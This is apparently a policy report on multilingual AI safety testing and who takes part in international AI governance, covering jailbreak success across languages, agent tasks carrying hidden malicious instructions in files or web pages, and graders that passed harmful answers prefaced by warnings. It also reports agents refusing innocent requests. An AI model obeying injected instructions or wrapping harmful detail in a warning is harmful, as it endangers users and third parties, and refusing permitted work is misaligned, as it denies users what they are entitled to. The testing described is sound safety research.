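### Safeguards and grading in different languages

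In the February exercise, speakers of each language judged whether the models' answers were safe and relevant. On average they accepted 85.1 per cent of one model's answers and 73.7 per cent of the other's, and every language scored within about 10 to 15 per cent of English. Safeguards were weakest against jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models gave acceptable answers only about half the time. In Kiswahili the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points, so a Kenyan user's safety depended heavily on which model an app's developer had chosen.

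Japanese and Korean were among the weakest languages, so the results do not divide neatly between rich and poor countries. English was not always the safest language, and on privacy it scored about 8 per cent below the best other language with one model and about 14 per cent below it with the other.

A third AI model also graded the answers, and Vij and colleagues compared its verdicts with the human ones. The two disagreed most often in these languages:

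| Language | Share of answers on which human and automated grading disagreed |
|---|---|
| Japanese | About 19% |
| Telugu | About 15% |
| Mandarin | About 11% |
| Farsi | About 9% |
| French | About 8% |
| Korean | About 7% |
| Cantonese, English, Kiswahili, Malay | No more than 5% each |

The automated and human graders usually disagreed because an answer opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information anyway. One prompt asked whether the user could run a DNA test on a lock of hair from a named man. The model explained what the test would need and advised seeing a lawyer. The automated grader accepted the answer because of the warning, but the human grader rejected it because the detail seemed to encourage the test.

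The July exercise tested agents with simulated tools. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of task. Some asked for something plainly harmful, such as a fake identity. Others were innocent, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained a hidden malicious instruction. The rest were innocent but easy to handle unsafely, for example because two contacts had the same name and the agent might send private data to the wrong one.

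The larger model passed between about 33 and 57 per cent of the tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one between 14 and 35 per cent. These figures exaggerate the danger, because an agent also failed if it refused an innocent request or could not work the tools. In English, agents failed about 30 per cent of the innocent tasks in these ways. English had a small overall advantage, at about 40 per cent, but only with the larger model. Seah and colleagues found no consistent pattern in safety across languages. With 156 tasks and one run for each language, a gap of two percentage points is about three tasks.

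Automated grading got worse, with the two AI models used as graders disagreeing with people on 15 to 36 per cent and 23 to 41 per cent of tasks respectively. The graders classed one request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. They disagreed with people most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, probably partly because one of the models officially supports only English.

Adan and colleagues note that the automated graders did worst in the languages of people who had the least control over the tests, but accept that the records cannot show that one caused the other. The February results count against a causal link and suggest that more control over a test does not guarantee that its grader will work in one's own language. Grading was worst in Japanese, although Japan helped lead that exercise and a Japanese research institute wrote one of the prompt sets. Kiswahili was among the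 four languages with the fewest disagreements, although Kenya had no part in designing the tools.

*MAPS* (2025), which translated four widely used agent benchmarks into eleven languages, found a more consistent decline outside English. Agents generally performed worse in those languages and were also more vulnerable in security-related tasks. The Network's finding of no clear pattern may partly reflect its small samples, and the two studies also used different models and tasks.

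Some tests depend on the country as well as the language, so translating them is not enough. One prompt in the February exercise tried to get a model to help infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian graders noted that the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so an answer that was unacceptable in one country could be harmless in another. Galdon Clavell and Magaard cite three Indian audits of commercial face and speech recognition, which found the systems much less accurate on Indian faces and voices than on Western benchmarks. Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, cite Ireri and colleagues (2026), who found that safety tests designed elsewhere do not transfer reliably to African countries, where infrastructure, state capacity and the range of languages differ.

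### What African governments emphasise

Iluobe and Selvan studied what African governments write about AI. They collected 35 speeches, press releases and statements issued between 2023 and 2026 by ten governments and the African Union, along with the AI strategies of 13 countries and the African Union. There were too few documents for statistical text analysis, so they read each one in full and rated it by hand. They rated the strategies on tone, emphasis on development, attention to safety and how specific the plans were.

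All 14 strategies put a high emphasis on development. Attention to safety varied much more:

| Attention to safety | Strategies |
|---|---|
| High | Morocco, Nigeria |
| Medium to high | African Union, Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda |
| Medium | South Africa |
| Low | Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal, Zambia |

Most of the risks the documents discuss concern disinformation, privacy, biased algorithms, cybersecurity and lost jobs. Iluobe and Selvan separate these from what they call structural risks, which include the concentration of power, dependence on foreign technology, the erosion of democracy and the dangers of more capable frontier systems. They found that structural risks receive "little attention", but they did not count how often the documents mention them.

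At one point in their conclusion, they go further and say that structural risks seem to get no attention at all, but their own examples contradict this. Kenya's strategy discusses the power of technology platforms and "data colonialism", and Morocco stressed the risks of advanced AI more than any other country. Many of the ratings also depend on judgement. Ethiopia's strategy scored medium to high on safety, while its speeches scored low.

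The African Union's own list of dangers is different again. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, describe four groups in its 2024 strategy:

- environmental risks, such as electronic waste and data centres' use of water
- system-level risks, such as bias and misuse of personal data
- structural risks, by which the Union means unemployment, intellectual property, gender inequality and unequal access to AI
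- risks to African values, including misinformation and the loss of indigenous knowledge

If these documents reflect what African governments would bring to the Network, those governments would probably add jobs, privacy, misinformation and the environment to its agenda. They would have less to add on weapons or loss of control. But a strategy written mainly to attract investment may not reliably predict how a government would act as a member. India's government also emphasizes inclusion and development, but once its banks felt threatened, it spent seven months bargaining for access to a model that finds software flaws.

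African governments may also not have freely chosen to pay little attention to advanced AI. Iluobe and Selvan consider the idea that governments short of schools and electricity put off safety as a luxury. They find it incomplete, partly because large technology companies influence which issues reach the policy agenda. They want African governments to pay more attention to structural risks, so they do not treat the present priorities as a preference that others should respect.

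### Wide membership, no models

The usual figure for who is missing from AI governance comes from the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity*, published in 2024. It examined seven international initiatives outside the UN, such as the AI principles of the OECD and the G20. Seven countries had joined all of them and 118 had joined none. A draft slide on the website of UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, gives the rest of the count:

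| Initiatives joined | Countries |
|---|---|
| All 7 | 7 |
| 6 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 7 |
| 3 | 10 |
| 2 | 23 |
| 1 | 21 |
| None | 118 |

The seven are the members of the G7: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States. More than four fifths of the UN's 193 members had joined two initiatives or fewer. The count depends partly on which initiatives were chosen, since a country cannot just decide to join the G20. It also leaves out UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions, in which every UN member could take part. It is also hard to tell from a signature who wrote the text. Still, nine of the 118 were among the 60 leading countries in AI, so lack of expertise does not explain every absence.

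The UN responded by creating two bodies that are open to everyone, a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The World Economic Forum's *The UN has moved to close the gap in AI governance* (2025) describes the aim as a "much more inclusive form" of governance. The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 for three years. They were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates and serve in a personal capacity, according to UN Secretary-General Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. At least four are from Africa, and others are from Brazil, Mexico, Pakistan, Iran, Russia and China, according to the members' list in the panel's preliminary report and IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* (2026).

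Two members of the UN's AI panel are American, but the US government insisted on a recorded vote over the appointments. UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* also reports an objection that the panel overreached its mandate. The panel has no models to test and instead assesses existing research every year. It can only summarise studies that somebody has carried out, which limits what it can do about neglected harms as well as frontier ones. Fewer than 20 published audits from most of the world's population would give it little evidence to assess.

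The International AI Safety Report has a similarly broad group of advisers. The governments at the 2023 Bletchley summit asked for the report before the Network existed, and independent experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio write it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard mistakenly call it the Network's first report and treat its contents as evidence of the institutes' narrow agenda. The confusion is understandable, since staff from Britain's AISI share the secretarial work with the Canadian research institute Mila.

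Twenty-nine countries nominated advisers for the 2026 edition. Three are African (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda) and three are Latin American (Brazil, Chile and Mexico). China and India also nominated advisers, but the United States did not. The advisers give only technical comments, and the writers have full control of the text.

The report narrowed in scope despite its broader group of advisers. The 2025 edition had covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, but Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) dropped these topics to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. The chapters on risk now cover crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, unreliability, loss of control, jobs and human autonomy. Bengio explains that the change followed extensive consultation and was meant to complement the UN panel's work. In a foreword to the 2026 edition,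 India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote that for India and the Global South, AI safety is closely tied to inclusion and institutional readiness, and called for fair access to data and computing power.

Leaving bias and privacy to the UN is reasonable in principle, but the two sets of risks then get different support. Frontier risks are covered by a report whose secretariat is drawn partly from an institute that tests unreleased models, while the other risks depend on a new panel without such a secretariat.

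### Whether absence causes the gap

The best evidence that membership matters is that members bring their own concerns. Kenya contributed ten fraud tasks to the July 2025 exercise, Japan contributed prompts about private individuals to the February one, and France supplied a set of tasks about hidden instructions. A Brazilian or Nigerian institute would very likely have contributed something too. Kenya's effect was small, though, at about 6 per cent of the tasks, and Singapore had already chosen fraud as a topic, partly because criminals everywhere use AI for it.

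The institutes don't audit welfare and hospital systems, more because of their mandates than because of their location. Governments set them up to study frontier models, and they don't audit welfare or hospital systems in their own countries either. Galdon Clavell and Magaard acknowledge this, but they argue that rich countries have other forms of scrutiny, while most of the Global South has none. If so, Brazil's hospitals would still need a different body to check their software even if Brazil joined the Network.

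Governments may also prefer not to examine the AI systems they use. Eticas delivered its audit of the child-welfare system in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never released it. They also withheld a second Eticas audit, of a national service that matches job seekers with vacancies. Brazil's AI plan commits about $4.25 billion up to 2028, with less than 0.5 per cent of that for oversight. People harmed by a faulty system may share few interests with the officials who would represent them in the Network, because those officials' colleagues often bought the system.

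Cost only partly explains whose risks are tested. Testing a frontier model for weapons knowledge or hacking skills takes rare specialists and a lot of computing, which most countries cannot afford, but many other evaluations are cheap. Adan and colleagues describe a Spanish team that used a single ordinary graphics card to test a model for reading pregnancy scans on images from hospitals in five African countries. The hospitals supplied the images, but the Spanish team designed the study and did the analysis. In Uganda, Sunbird AI needed only about 20 hours on high-end chips, paid for by an American foundation, to study speech recognition in two African languages. Groups like these mostly lack steady funding and permanent staff, so they can rarely repeat a test when a new model comes out.

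The strongest defence of the present agenda is that everyone shares frontier risks. If a model helped someone release a dangerous pathogen, Kenya would suffer along with Britain, and one competent test could protect both. This view is also common outside the Network. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), written largely by Chinese researchers, argues that AI risks cross borders and that no country can escape them. It concludes that the UN should be at the centre of the response, so agreeing that the risks are shared does not settle who should take part in governing them.

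Shared risk is also a good reason to test in more languages. A criminal in London can type a request in Kiswahili using a translation program, so a safeguard that fails half the time in Kiswahili is a problem for Britain too. An institute that tested only in English could wrongly report that a model was hard to misuse. Countries with and without early access therefore share an interest in this testing, and the cheapest improvement is probably to pay more speakers of untested languages to check models' answers.

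Nobody has shown that admitting more governments would change the main agenda. The natural test would be to compare the Network's work before and after a country from an unrepresented region joined, but the Network has had the same ten members since its first meeting.
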